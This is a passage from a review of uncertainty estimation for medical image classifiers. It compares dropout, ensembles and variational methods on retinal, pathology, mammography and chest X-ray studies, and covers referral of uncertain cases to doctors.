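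The HER2 test is large enough to give a more precise estimate. The same AUROC would have an interval of about 0.74 to 0.86, or slightly wider because some patients supplied several samples. However, its reference standard is less reliable. The three pathologists all gave the same score in only 75.9% of the test cases, and in 68.9% of those scored 2+, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be scores that a reasonable pathologist would also have given. The researchers had also excluded samples on which experts disagreed substantially. This was reasonable because such samples have no reliable label, but a hospital would still receive them, and an uncertainty estimate ought to be most useful for them.

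Neither the HER2 study nor the stroke study compares its referrals with those based on softmax entropy from a single run. The HER2 score divides confidence by standard deviation, so it also depends on ordinary confidence. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a sample with a confidence of 0.9 scores 18 and one with a confidence of 0.6 scores 12. If both are predictions of 1+, where the cutoff is 16.2, the system keeps the first and rejects the second only because their confidence differs.

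The HER2 researchers used a dropout rate of 70% and found that they caught fewer mistakes at lower rates. The stroke researchers tried rates from 1% to 50% and chose 1%, which best separated right from wrong answers on their validation images. With so few units dropped, the 20 runs can hardly differ, so the entropy of their average must be close to that of a single run without dropout. The stroke result therefore supports plain softmax entropy more than variational inference.

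### Variational uncertainty against plain softmax entropy

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the referral studies. They assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 public collections, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) and age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina). Some of the retinopathy photographs come from the competition that Leibig and colleagues used. For testing, they drew only on images that the original publishers had set aside as test images, about 6,000 for retinopathy, and kept a fifth of these for calibration.

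They tested three models: one that started from a network trained on general photographs, one that started from a network trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal photographs, and one trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult images and is meant to improve calibration. For each model, they compared softmax confidence from one run with the spread of 50 dropout runs and with an ensemble of five. The table gives the AURC, which is the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

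| Model and disease | Softmax confidence | Dropout spread | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, macular degeneration | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.172 |
| General, retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.216 |
| General, glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.132 |
| Retinal, macular degeneration | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Retinal, retinopathy | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.212 |
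| Retinal, glaucoma | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| Focal loss, macular degeneration | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.126 | 0.171 |
| Focal loss, retinopathy | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.164 | 0.274 |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.177 |

Dropout spread did better than softmax confidence in one of the nine rows, tied in one and did worse in seven. The same was true of the entropy of the ensemble's average, though it was usually worse by very little. Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, did worse in every row. Softmax entropy has no separate column because, with two classes, it ranks the images in the same order as softmax confidence.

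One would expect mutual information, which measures disagreement between the sampled networks, to identify mistakes poorly when the test images resemble the training images. Many mistakes then fall on borderline cases, for which the networks can all give similar, uncertain predictions. Disagreement should matter more when the images are unfamiliar.

Sampling did not improve calibration either. For macular degeneration, the general model had an ECE of 0.257 in a single run, 0.264 with dropout and 0.270 with the ensemble. The error is probably this large because training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which raised the predicted risk of disease. Every sampled network shares that bias, so averaging their predictions does not remove it.

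Jebeli and colleagues' results are strong evidence against adding a little dropout to the end of a large pretrained model, which is the easiest and probably the most tempting option. They are weaker evidence about networks that are random throughout. Jebeli and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a final linear layer, with 10% dropout in that layer alone. Five such layers, all using the same fixed features, have little room to differ in their predictions. Leibig and colleagues had dropout after every convolutional layer, and the spread of their predictions did help. In Abboud and colleagues' tests, the leading variants on skin photographs all had a variational first layer, where the noise passes through the whole network.

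But the large comparisons by Bernhardt and colleagues and by Jaeger and colleagues, described in the first section, included methods with dropout inside the network, and neither found that these methods consistently outperformed softmax. The studies that favour dropout or variational layers often lack a softmax baseline or use a weak one. In the 2017 retinopathy test, the softmax ranking was worse than random, which is unusual enough to suggest a problem with that network.

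Current evidence suggests that, on images from the same source as the training data, variational methods are about as good as softmax entropy at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Some networks with random early layers may do somewhat better. Averaging predictions across runs may also raise accuracy by a percentage point or two, even if the uncertainty estimate is no better.

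Test-time augmentation, which is not a variational method, gave the largest improvements in Jebeli and colleagues' tests. It runs the network on altered copies of the same photograph (20 in these tests), averages the answers and uses their spread as the uncertainty. For the general model, it cut the AURC from 0.126 to 0.052 for macular degeneration and from 0.078 to 0.042 for glaucoma. It did better than softmax confidence in four of the nine rows and worse in the other five, including all three for retinopathy.

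Part of augmentation's success may have nothing to do with uncertainty. With the retinal model, augmentation lowered the AURC for macular degeneration from 0.162 to 0.072, while the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.883 to 0.810. The model became worse at distinguishing diseased eyes from healthy ones but made fewer mistakes at the fixed cutoff of 0.5. Averaging probably moved the scores of many healthy eyes back below a cutoff that training had made too easy to cross. Adjusting the cutoff or the calibration intercept might have worked as well without the 20 runs.

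After the least certain 10% of photographs were referred, the error rate on the rest was higher for retinopathy than for the other two diseases, with every model and ranking method. With the general model, 24.5% of the remaining retinopathy answers were wrong when photographs were referred by softmax confidence, and 25.8% when they were referred by dropout spread. If a retinopathy screening programme accepted a 5% error rate on the photographs it did not refer, it would have to refer 94% of them all, even with the best combination of model and method.

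## Tests on images from new hospitals, cameras and populations

Most hospitals that use a diagnostic network did not supply its training images. Their scanners, staining methods and patients differ from those in the training data, so the network is likely to make more mistakes there, and at first nobody knows how many. Uncertainty estimates matter most in these hospitals, as a warning of possible errors. Good results on familiar images don't show that the estimates will still work, because a network can give suitably high uncertainty for borderline cases but low uncertainty for kinds of images it was never trained on.

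After a change of camera, the uncertainty estimate still has to be higher for the network's wrong answers than for its right ones. If a patient has a disease that is not among the network's possible diagnoses, the estimate has to be high enough to flag the patient, whatever the network answers.

### Calibration under growing distortion

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how networks' confidence changed as everyday images became more distorted. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to two collections of photographs. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew.

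Temperature scaling calibrated predictions well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply with distortion, because a temperature fitted to undistorted images is too low once the model becomes more overconfident.

On the digits, the mean-field network was the least accurate method for ordinary images but had the best Brier score for strongly altered ones, because it made fewer confident errors. On the photographs, deep ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the width of a single network did not produce the same gain, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

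### Retinal photographs from another country

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford adapted the retinopathy test of Leibig and colleagues to test networks under distribution shift. They trained networks to detect moderate or worse disease, using the same 35,126 competition photographs and keeping a fifth for validation. They then tested the networks on photographs from India, which came from different equipment and a different population.

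Each network had about 2.5 million parameters, and the researchers trained nine copies per method. They ranked photographs by predictive entropy and referred the most uncertain ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the remaining photographs.

| Method | Familiar, all kept | Familiar, half referred | Indian, all kept | Indian, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
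| Mean-field inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

Every method was less accurate on the Indian photographs, but referral still helped about as much as on familiar images for all except the ordinary network. With dropout, for example, it added 5.5 points, compared with 6.8 on familiar images. These methods' rankings of cases by uncertainty therefore remained mostly useful.

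The ordinary network and the dropout network had identical weights and differed only in whether dropout stayed on for 100 runs, so the averaging accounts for the whole gap between them. Both networks were weak, however. Only 19.2% of the familiar test photographs showed the disease, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 80.8% of the time.

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended this work with a 50-layer network about ten times as large. They tested on 2,929 photographs from India and added a second kind of shift, *severity shift*, in which they trained networks only on eyes with no, mild or moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe disease.

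They also compared more variational methods:

- *Radial mean-field* inference changes how the noise is drawn, so that a typical set of weights lies closer to the mean.
- *Function-space* inference penalizes unusual outputs instead of unusual weights. In this study, only the last layer was random.
- *Rank-1* inference keeps the weights fixed and multiplies each layer by a pair of short random vectors, which needs far fewer random numbers.

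The next table gives their percentages as numbers of mistakes, averaged over six training runs. Each ensemble has three networks. Referring half the photographs at random would leave half the mistakes.

| Method | Indian: all mistakes | Indian: left after referring half | Severe disease: all mistakes | Severe disease: left after referring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 404 | 182 | 902 | 120 |
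| Monte Carlo dropout | 387 | 174 | 479 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 366 | 111 | 899 | 180 |
| Mean-field | 466 | 116 | 1,004 | 234 |
| Radial mean-field | 826 | 271 | 1,692 | 717 |
| Function-space | 363 | 136 | 1,107 | 203 |
| Rank-1 | 404 | 126 | 1,145 | 307 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 381 | 92 | 934 | 222 |

For the ordinary and dropout networks, referring the most uncertain Indian photographs was little better than referring photographs at random. The mean-field network made more mistakes before any referral, but they were much easier to identify from its uncertainty. The deep ensemble's uncertainty was also a good guide to its mistakes.

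The differences between the methods grew as the researchers referred more photographs. Before any referral, all four methods had diagnostic AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94 on the Indian photographs. When they referred 70%, the AUC on the rest was 0.55 for the ordinary network, 0.65 for dropout, 0.67 for the deep ensemble and 0.93 for mean-field inference.

AUC can fall sharply like this while accuracy stays fairly high. Suppose 900 healthy and 100 diseased eyes remain after referral, and the network confidently calls 50 of the diseased eyes healthy, with scores mixed in among those of the healthy eyes. Accuracy is then 95%, but the AUC is only 0.75. The ordinary network was 85.4% accurate on the 30% of eyes where it was most confident. Together with an AUC near 0.5, this suggests that nearly all its confident answers were "no disease", and that about one in seven of those eyes had it.

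The usual measures did not reveal this problem. The British screening standard requires detecting 85% of diseased eyes and clearing 80% of healthy ones. Nearly every network met it on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout networks met it on the familiar ones.

The ranking reversed in the test on severe disease, where every eye was diseased and each mistake was therefore a missed case. Dropout missed about half as many cases as the ordinary network, and only nine after half the eyes were referred. Mean-field inference did no better than the ordinary network, and many of its missed cases had low uncertainty. Its results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact order of the weaker methods is unclear, but dropout was clearly ahead.

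### What the variational advantage costs

The two studies used the same training photographs and the same Indian collection, but mean-field inference did worse than dropout in the first and better in the second. Filos and colleagues made the mean-field network narrower, so that its means and standard deviations together numbered no more than the other networks' weights. Band and colleagues used a larger network and the competition winner's image processing, and their networks separated diseased from healthy Indian eyes far better, with an AUC above 0.9, compared with about 0.75 for Filos and colleagues. A method's rank therefore depends on the network and how it is trained.

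The second study also departed from standard mean-field inference. The researchers scaled down the penalty for distance from the prior and tied the prior's mean to the learned mean of each weight, so the penalty acted only on the deviations. Memory limits allowed only one draw of the weights per training step, and the method needed more powerful processors than the others.

The mean-field network's ranking came with lower accuracy. On familiar photographs its AUC was 0.83, against 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for dropout. Its calibration error on the Indian photographs was 0.13, the same as the ordinary network's. Averaging three mean-field networks cut this error to 0.06 and left the fewest mistakes after referral. However, a hospital would have to store six numbers per weight and run each image 15 times, five for each network.

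Abboud and colleagues found a similar trade-off on artificially altered images, where the fully variational network detected errors well but did not scale to large datasets. A developer who expects doctors to check many cases might accept a somewhat less accurate network that is good at flagging its mistakes. If doctors can check only a few cases, the extra mistakes matter more.

Small amounts of local data may help more than the choice of method. Band and colleagues repeated the comparison after using 733 labelled Indian photographs to help choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate and dropout rate. They never trained on these photographs, yet accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates improved significantly on the separate Indian test set.

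### Why exact averaging can fail on changed images

A closer approximation to the posterior may not remove these inconsistencies. The near-exact sampling described earlier did no better than one ordinary network on corrupted photographs. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced this to weights that the training images do not determine.

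Images of handwritten digits have black corners, so the corner pixels are zero in every training image. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on the fit to the labels, so its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. This does not affect predictions while the corners stay black. But when a new image has grey corners, each sampled network multiplies the grey values by weights drawn at random from the prior and passes the result to the next layer.

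The effect can be large because the contributions of many weights add up. Suppose 1,000 border pixels change from 0 to 0.1, and each attached weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. The input to a first-layer unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. Averaging over many networks does not cancel these shifts, because ReLU units pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero.

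Ordinary training happens to avoid the problem because its penalty on large weights shrinks a weight to zero if it does not improve the fit, so the network ignores the border whatever its colour. Dropout avoids it too, because switching a zero weight on or off changes nothing.

The same thing happens whenever the inputs have a fixed linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training images, those images determine only the sum of the two weights, and the exact posterior leaves the difference between the weights as uncertain as it was under the prior. When a new scanner makes the pixels differ, the prediction depends on that difference and becomes more uncertain.

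Mean-field inference avoids this version of the problem because it understates variance. It can make the sum of the two weights certain only by making each weight certain, which also makes their difference certain. This does not help with pixels that are always black in the training images. Narrowing the distribution of a weight that never affects the fit does not improve the ELBO, so full optimization would return that distribution to the prior.

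Accuracy fell sharply in the experiments. The sampled posterior of a 20-layer network classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, although the sampled posterior had been more accurate by over five percentage points on the original photographs. With one choice of prior, sampled networks did no better than guessing on digits with added fog, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The sampled networks were more robust with a prior that is narrow in directions along which the training images never vary.

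Retinal photographs also have dark surrounds, and some of the Indian ones had dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina. A similar failure is plausible with these photographs, but Band and colleagues did not sample from any exact posteriors, so their benchmark cannot confirm it.

### Tissue from an unseen hospital

More recent work often keeps a large pretrained network frozen and fits a small probabilistic model to its output, which makes sampling practical. Zheng and colleagues used this approach to classify small patches of lymph node tissue as containing breast cancer or not. Their frozen network had been trained on about 40 million tissue images, and they reduced its output for each patch to 512 numbers. They trained the small model on 302,000 patches from three hospitals in the CAMELYON17 collection and tested it on 85,000 from another hospital.

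The classifier on top is a Gaussian process. It gives every patch a hidden score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability of cancer. Before seeing any labels, the model assumes that similar patches have similar scores, with a correlation of

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two descriptions and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly similarity fades. Two patches at a distance of ℓ have a correlation of 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is only 0.01. A patch far from all the training patches keeps a score near zero with a wide spread, and so a probability near 0.5.

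The researchers compared 1,000 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a variational fit, which replaces the posterior over scores with a bell curve. They also trained ordinary neural networks, but only once each. The table shows the results for the unseen hospital.

| Model | ECE | Cancerous patches missed | Accuracy | Diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, variational | 0.173 | 30.4% | 84.8% | 0.994 |
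| Gaussian process, sampled | 0.021 | 3.1% | 97.3% | 0.992 |
| Small neural network on the same features | 0.189 | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.956 |
| U-Net on the raw images | 0.092 | 21.7% | 81.7% | 0.893 |

The variational model's calibration error was about eight times as high as the sampled model's, and it missed ten times as many cancerous patches. On a separate benchmark of similar patches, the calibration gap was much smaller, with an expected calibration error of 0.087 for the variational model and 0.049 for the sampled one.

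The two Gaussian processes nevertheless had similar AUROCs, so they ranked the patches almost equally well. The variational model's probabilities of cancer seem to have been consistently too low, so that many cancerous patches fell below the 0.5 cutoff. Correcting the calibration intercept on some labelled local patches might have removed most of the difference between the models.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the variational fit understated the posterior's variance. This can make probabilities too extreme, but it does not explain the missed cancers. If a score follows a bell curve, widening the curve without moving its average brings the probability closer to 0.5 but not past it, so the two models must also have differed in their average scores. They used different methods to choose reference patches, and only the variational model adjusted ℓ during training. The researchers say that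 the comparison does not isolate the inference method as the cause.

The result applies only partly to neural networks. A Gaussian process with this correlation becomes less certain with distance from the training data, but a network with random weights is not guaranteed to. The sampler also had to explore only 200 dimensions, and a fixed network had already turned the images into features. The closest neural-network equivalent is a frozen network with a variational last layer. In the digit and photograph experiments, where all the weights were random, near-exact sampling did worse than cruder methods on changed images. The study is therefore better evidence that calibration can fail at a new hospital, even when ranking does not, than evidence for sampling in general.

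### Diseases outside the model's list

A classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer will also label a slide of bladder cancer as one of them. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a classifier on 698 slides from 631 patients with cancers of other organs. The researchers' system, TRUECAM, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, according to Vanderbilt Health, where some of them work.

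TRUECAM replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that very different images keep very different representations. It needs one run per image. It also cuts each slide into small tiles and discards those that don't help distinguish the two lung cancers, which removed two-thirds of the training tiles. The AUROC below measures how well each method separated slides of other organs from lung slides.

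| Method | AUROC for other cancers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.876 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 |
| Gaussian process layer | 0.898 |
| Gaussian process layer, ambiguous tiles removed | 0.949 |

Dropout added almost nothing to the ordinary network, and removing tiles helped more than adding the Gaussian process layer. The best familiarity score was ordinary softmax confidence averaged over tiles, which outperformed the Gaussian process layer's uncertainty.

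TRUECAM also uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. It uses held-out patients to calibrate the sets so that they contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, here 95%. This guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the held-out ones. When the test also included an equal number of patients with other cancers, such as bladder cancer, the rate fell to 47.8%, because the sets could include only two types of lung cancer and so never contained the right diagnosis for the added patients.

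Screening out the other cancers first restored the rate, but to catch 99% of them, the system also had to reject 39% of the lung cancer patients. If a clinic sent 1,000 patients with lung cancer and ten with other cancers, the system would flag about 400 of them, only about ten correctly. Alternatively, the system can let some slides of other cancers through and compensate by widening its sets of diagnoses, so that it answers "either" more often.

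On 1,306 lung slides from a separate collection, the version of the system with the Gaussian process layer was 7.2% more accurate than the ordinary network and 4.9% more accurate than dropout. Its accuracy was higher when the least familiar slides were set aside.

Other recent systems for unfamiliar diseases also use methods other than variational inference. *Uncertainty-aware ensemble of foundation models differentiates glioblastoma from its mimics* combines several pretrained pathology models. It separated glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lymphoma of the brain with AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.996 in five independent groups of patients. It also picks out samples of 67 rarer cancers that are neither glioblastoma nor lymphoma.

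Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarizes a study by Dippel and colleagues of models that look for rare changes in biopsies of the digestive tract without training on each disease. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes. Subtle changes are difficult for any method that measures how unusual an image looks, because the tissue still resembles the normal samples in the training data.

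## Simulated workflows that pass uncertain cases to a doctor

In the tests of the last two sections, no doctor reads the images that the classifier refers. Some researchers simulate this step with past cases that doctors have already read and whose diagnosis is now known. They run a classifier on the images and apply a rule such as "the classifier decides when it is sure, and doctors decide otherwise", using the doctors' original answers for the referred cases. They then compare the combined result with what the doctors achieved alone.

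If the classifier refers a share r of the cases, the accuracy of the combination is

$$A_{\text{combined}} = A_{\text{classifier}} + r\,(D_{\text{ref}} - C_{\text{ref}})$$

A_classifier is the classifier's accuracy on all cases, and D and C are the doctors' and the classifier's accuracies on the referred cases. Referral therefore improves overall accuracy only if doctors are more accurate than the classifier on the cases it is unsure of.

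Above all, the calculation assumes that doctors would read the referred cases as they did originally, when the cases were mixed with easy ones and no machine was involved. Doctors who receive only referred cases might look harder, tire sooner, or expect disease more or less often. Knowing that a classifier was unsure might also change how they read an image.

Testing on old records also slightly favours the doctors who first read the images, because the records contain only the follow-up tests that doctors ordered at the time. If a classifier recalls a woman whose mammogram the radiologists cleared, there is no biopsy to check, and the recall counts as a false alarm unless a cancer was found later.

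### Screening mammograms in Utrecht

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every examination. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center ran their simulation on 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers in this group, and another 34 appeared between screenings. *Radiology* published the study in 2025, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarized it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

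The researchers' system finds suspicious regions, classifies each one with a neural network, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. It also estimates the uncertainty of the classification step. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination whatever its score. Otherwise the score alone determines whether the woman must come back for more tests.

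The researchers divided the women into two equal groups. Using the first group, they chose the two thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. In the second group, radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations. Per 1,000 examinations, the combined system recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* mistakenly gives these rates as percentages, which would mean that screening found cancer in one woman in fifteen.

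The system was not an especially good reader. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports a diagnostic AUC of 0.92. At the same false-alarm rate as double reading, the system found 61.6% of the cancers, while double reading found 72.3%. If it had decided every case alone and found about as many cancers as the radiologists, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as they did. The reduction in workload therefore depended on picking out the examinations that the system could handle.

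| | System certain | System uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Diagnostic AUC of the system | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Cancers found by double reading | 88.9% | about 60% |

The last figure is an estimate from the other published rates. The second group had about 20,700 examinations and 188 cancers. Double reading found about 137 of these cancers, including 69 of the 77 in examinations where the system was certain, so it found about 68 of the 110 in the uncertain examinations. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the system found difficult. Referring these examinations leaves the radiologists' results unchanged, including the cancers they missed, so the combined system could match double reading but had little room to beat it.

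Cancer was almost as common in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in the full set (about 9.1 per 1,000). Radiologists would therefore not have had to adjust to a very different cancer rate, which makes the replay's main assumption easier to accept here. But dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see, was more common in the uncertain group. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes that the study did not measure reading time, so reading 38.1% fewer examinations may reduce reading time by less than 38.1%.

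The system would have made 19% of the recalls by itself, or about 93 in the second group. Since the replay missed only one of the cancers that radiologists had found in the examinations classed as certain, roughly 70 of these 93 women must have had cancer. Verboom suggests in an interview (AJMC, *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings*, 2025) that a radiologist check these recalls, because it is hard to explain a recall to a woman when no person made the decision. This would add less than half a percentage point to the share of examinations that radiologists read.

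The missed cancer was an early breast cancer, confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. The system gave her examination a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the second did, and she came back for tests only after arbitration. Two other women, both with invasive cancer, had scores of 40 and 44, too low for a recall, but the system sent them to radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98.

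The researchers also tried a more conventional rule that ignores uncertainty and sends the examinations with the highest scores to radiologists. Radiologists then had to read 91.1% of examinations to maintain the same results. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the uncertainty estimate. Under the conventional rule, the system can only clear women, so it cannot make up for any cancers it misses. Under the uncertainty-based rule, it can also recall women and may catch cancers that the radiologists missed. Some of the difference between 61.9% and 91.1% could come from this ability to recall women.

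All the examinations came from one screening unit and one make of scanner, and the thresholds were set and tested on women from the same programme. Verboom does not expect the figures to apply in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each examination.

### Whether the entropy score was variational

The Utrecht researchers compared eight uncertainty scores. Some used the spread of predictions across Monte Carlo dropout runs, and others used only the network's predicted probability. The researchers calculated each score either for the most suspicious region or for all regions. With three of the scores, the system could take over some examinations without worse results. The best score was the entropy of the mean probability of cancer in the most suspicious region.

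The mean is probably an average over random runs. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, an earlier study of the same kind of examinations by Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), used *stochastic layer depth*, a form of Monte Carlo dropout that skips randomly chosen layers of the network in each run instead of single units. They compared the variance of the runs with the entropy of their average.

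If the 2025 score was built the same way, it is only slightly variational, because the entropy of the runs' average does not show whether the runs disagreed.

The 2024 results also give little reason to prefer disagreement between runs as a measure of uncertainty. The researchers tested 6,477 suspicious regions from 734 examinations, half of them with cancer. At the same specificity as double reading, the network found 92.1% of malignant regions. Among the half of regions with the lowest uncertainty, it found 96.9% of the malignant ones with one uncertainty score and 97.1% with the other. In the larger study, simple scores did at least as well as those that needed more computation. The Utrecht replay is therefore good evidence for passing uncertain cases to a doctor, but not for using variational inference to find them.

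### Chest X-rays in intensive care

Doctors can also do better than a classifier on the cases it is unsure of, even when the classifier is better overall. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure that kills about 40% of patients and that doctors often miss. They used 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. Nine physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, had each rated between 123 and all 414 of the X-rays on a scale from 1 (certainly not the syndrome) to 8 (certainly the syndrome).

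The classifier was an ordinary 121-layer network, not a variational model, and ran once per image. The researchers calibrated its output by fitting a curve to validation images. They treated a prediction as uncertain when its probability was between 0.357 and 0.643, which corresponds to a rating of 4 or 5.

The classifier was unsure about 20.8% of the X-rays. On these, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the classifier 59.6%. The classifier's overall accuracy was 84.7%, so the formula at the start of this section gives a workflow accuracy of 0.847 + 0.208 × (0.698 − 0.596) = 0.868. The replay gave 0.869.

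| Who decides | Accuracy | X-rays physicians read |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 | 100% |
| Classifier alone | 0.847 | none |
| Physician, or the classifier if the physician is unsure | 0.824 | 100% |
| Classifier, or a physician if the classifier is unsure | 0.869 | 20.8% |
| Weighted average of both ratings | 0.871 | 100% |
| Physician, with a second physician if the classifier disagrees | 0.871 | 122.9% |

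Letting the classifier go first was nearly as accurate as the best alternatives and needed far less reading. Letting the physician go first helped less because physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of X-rays. The classifier was much more accurate on those (0.794 against 0.626), but there were too few to raise overall accuracy by much. Some physicians were also wrong fairly often when they felt sure, and this workflow cannot correct those mistakes because it uses the classifier only when the physician is unsure.

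The 20.8% is about 86 X-rays, so the physicians' advantage is about nine correct answers. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap (0.623 to 0.767 for physicians, 0.498 to 0.695 for the classifier). Using the classifier first did better than the physician working alone for eight of the nine physicians, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. The correct answer for each X-ray was the majority opinion of the other physicians, so a physician's "mistake" was a disagreement with that majority.

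Farzaneh and colleagues acknowledge that the replay was hypothetical. The physicians did not see the classifier's output, and they might have rated their certainty differently if they had known they could hand over a case. The reduction in workload is probably also smaller than 79.2%, because physicians look at these X-rays for other reasons, such as checking the position of a breathing tube.

One way to relax the main assumption is to collect new readings in which doctors see the machine's output. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in Tehran, with two to five years of mammography experience, each read 300 examinations. They read each examination first alone and then with the classifier's marks and risk score, and could revise the first reading. The researchers then applied several rules to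 the results, including one in which the classifier decided whenever the radiologist was unsure, which reverses the Utrecht rule. The combination they highlight took the more severe of the two opinions and had an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.830 for unaided reading. The classifier's risk score was not a variational estimate, and the radiologists received no measure of its uncertainty.

### Choosing random layers for the combined decision

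The Utrecht and Michigan researchers looked for a good rule for a fixed network, while Kampen and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, changed the network itself. On two medical classification tasks, they found that the relation between the network's uncertainty and human uncertainty depended on which of its weights were random. They then built a method that takes human uncertainty into account and chooses which weights to make random to get the best combined human and machine decision.

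For the partly variational networks in the earlier sections, Abboud and colleagues chose between a variational first and last layer by the network's own calibration and error detection. A network that is unsure about the same images as doctors can score well on both measures and still refer the cases on which doctors help least. A hospital that plans to refer cases would do better to choose the layers by the combined accuracy of the network and the human readers, which requires several human readings of each image in the development data. The combined decision in this study is calculated from both sets of opinions, so it also assumes that people would give the same answers if they worked alongside the network.

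### A language model that acts on the uncertainty

Referral rules like these are fixed in advance. A hospital could instead give the classifier's output to another program that decides when to pass a case to a doctor. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested this with Monte Carlo dropout in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. They trained a network of about 21 million weights on 137,593 chest radiographs from a German hospital to detect eight findings: an enlarged heart, congestion, and fluid, opacities and collapsed tissue in each lung. They ran each radiograph through the network 30 times with 10% of units switched off at random, and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. The prediction came from a single run without dropout.

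The researchers first checked whether this spread behaves like epistemic uncertainty. They trained ten networks on between 0.1% and 100% of the images, and the spread was lower for networks trained on more data. The dropout rate and weight penalty stayed the same, so this result partly answers the objection that dropout uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate. But a network with more images also takes more training steps per pass through them, which could explain part of the difference.

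The spread also changed with the length of training. It fell during the first 20 to 30 passes, then rose along with the loss on validation images as the network began to overfit. A rising spread is therefore a useful warning of overfitting. However, a Bayesian posterior depends on the training data, not on how long training lasts, so some of the spread comes from the state of the trained weights, not only from what the network has had no chance to learn.

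The error-detection test used 500 radiographs from patients who were not in the training data, with eight predictions each. Ranking the predictions by the ordinary network's confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.74. Combining that confidence with the dropout spread raised it to 0.77, a small but real gain of 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033). Many of the studies in earlier sections did not compare dropout with the ordinary network's confidence, as this one does. The comparison does not show whether the average of the 30 runs would have done as well as their spread.

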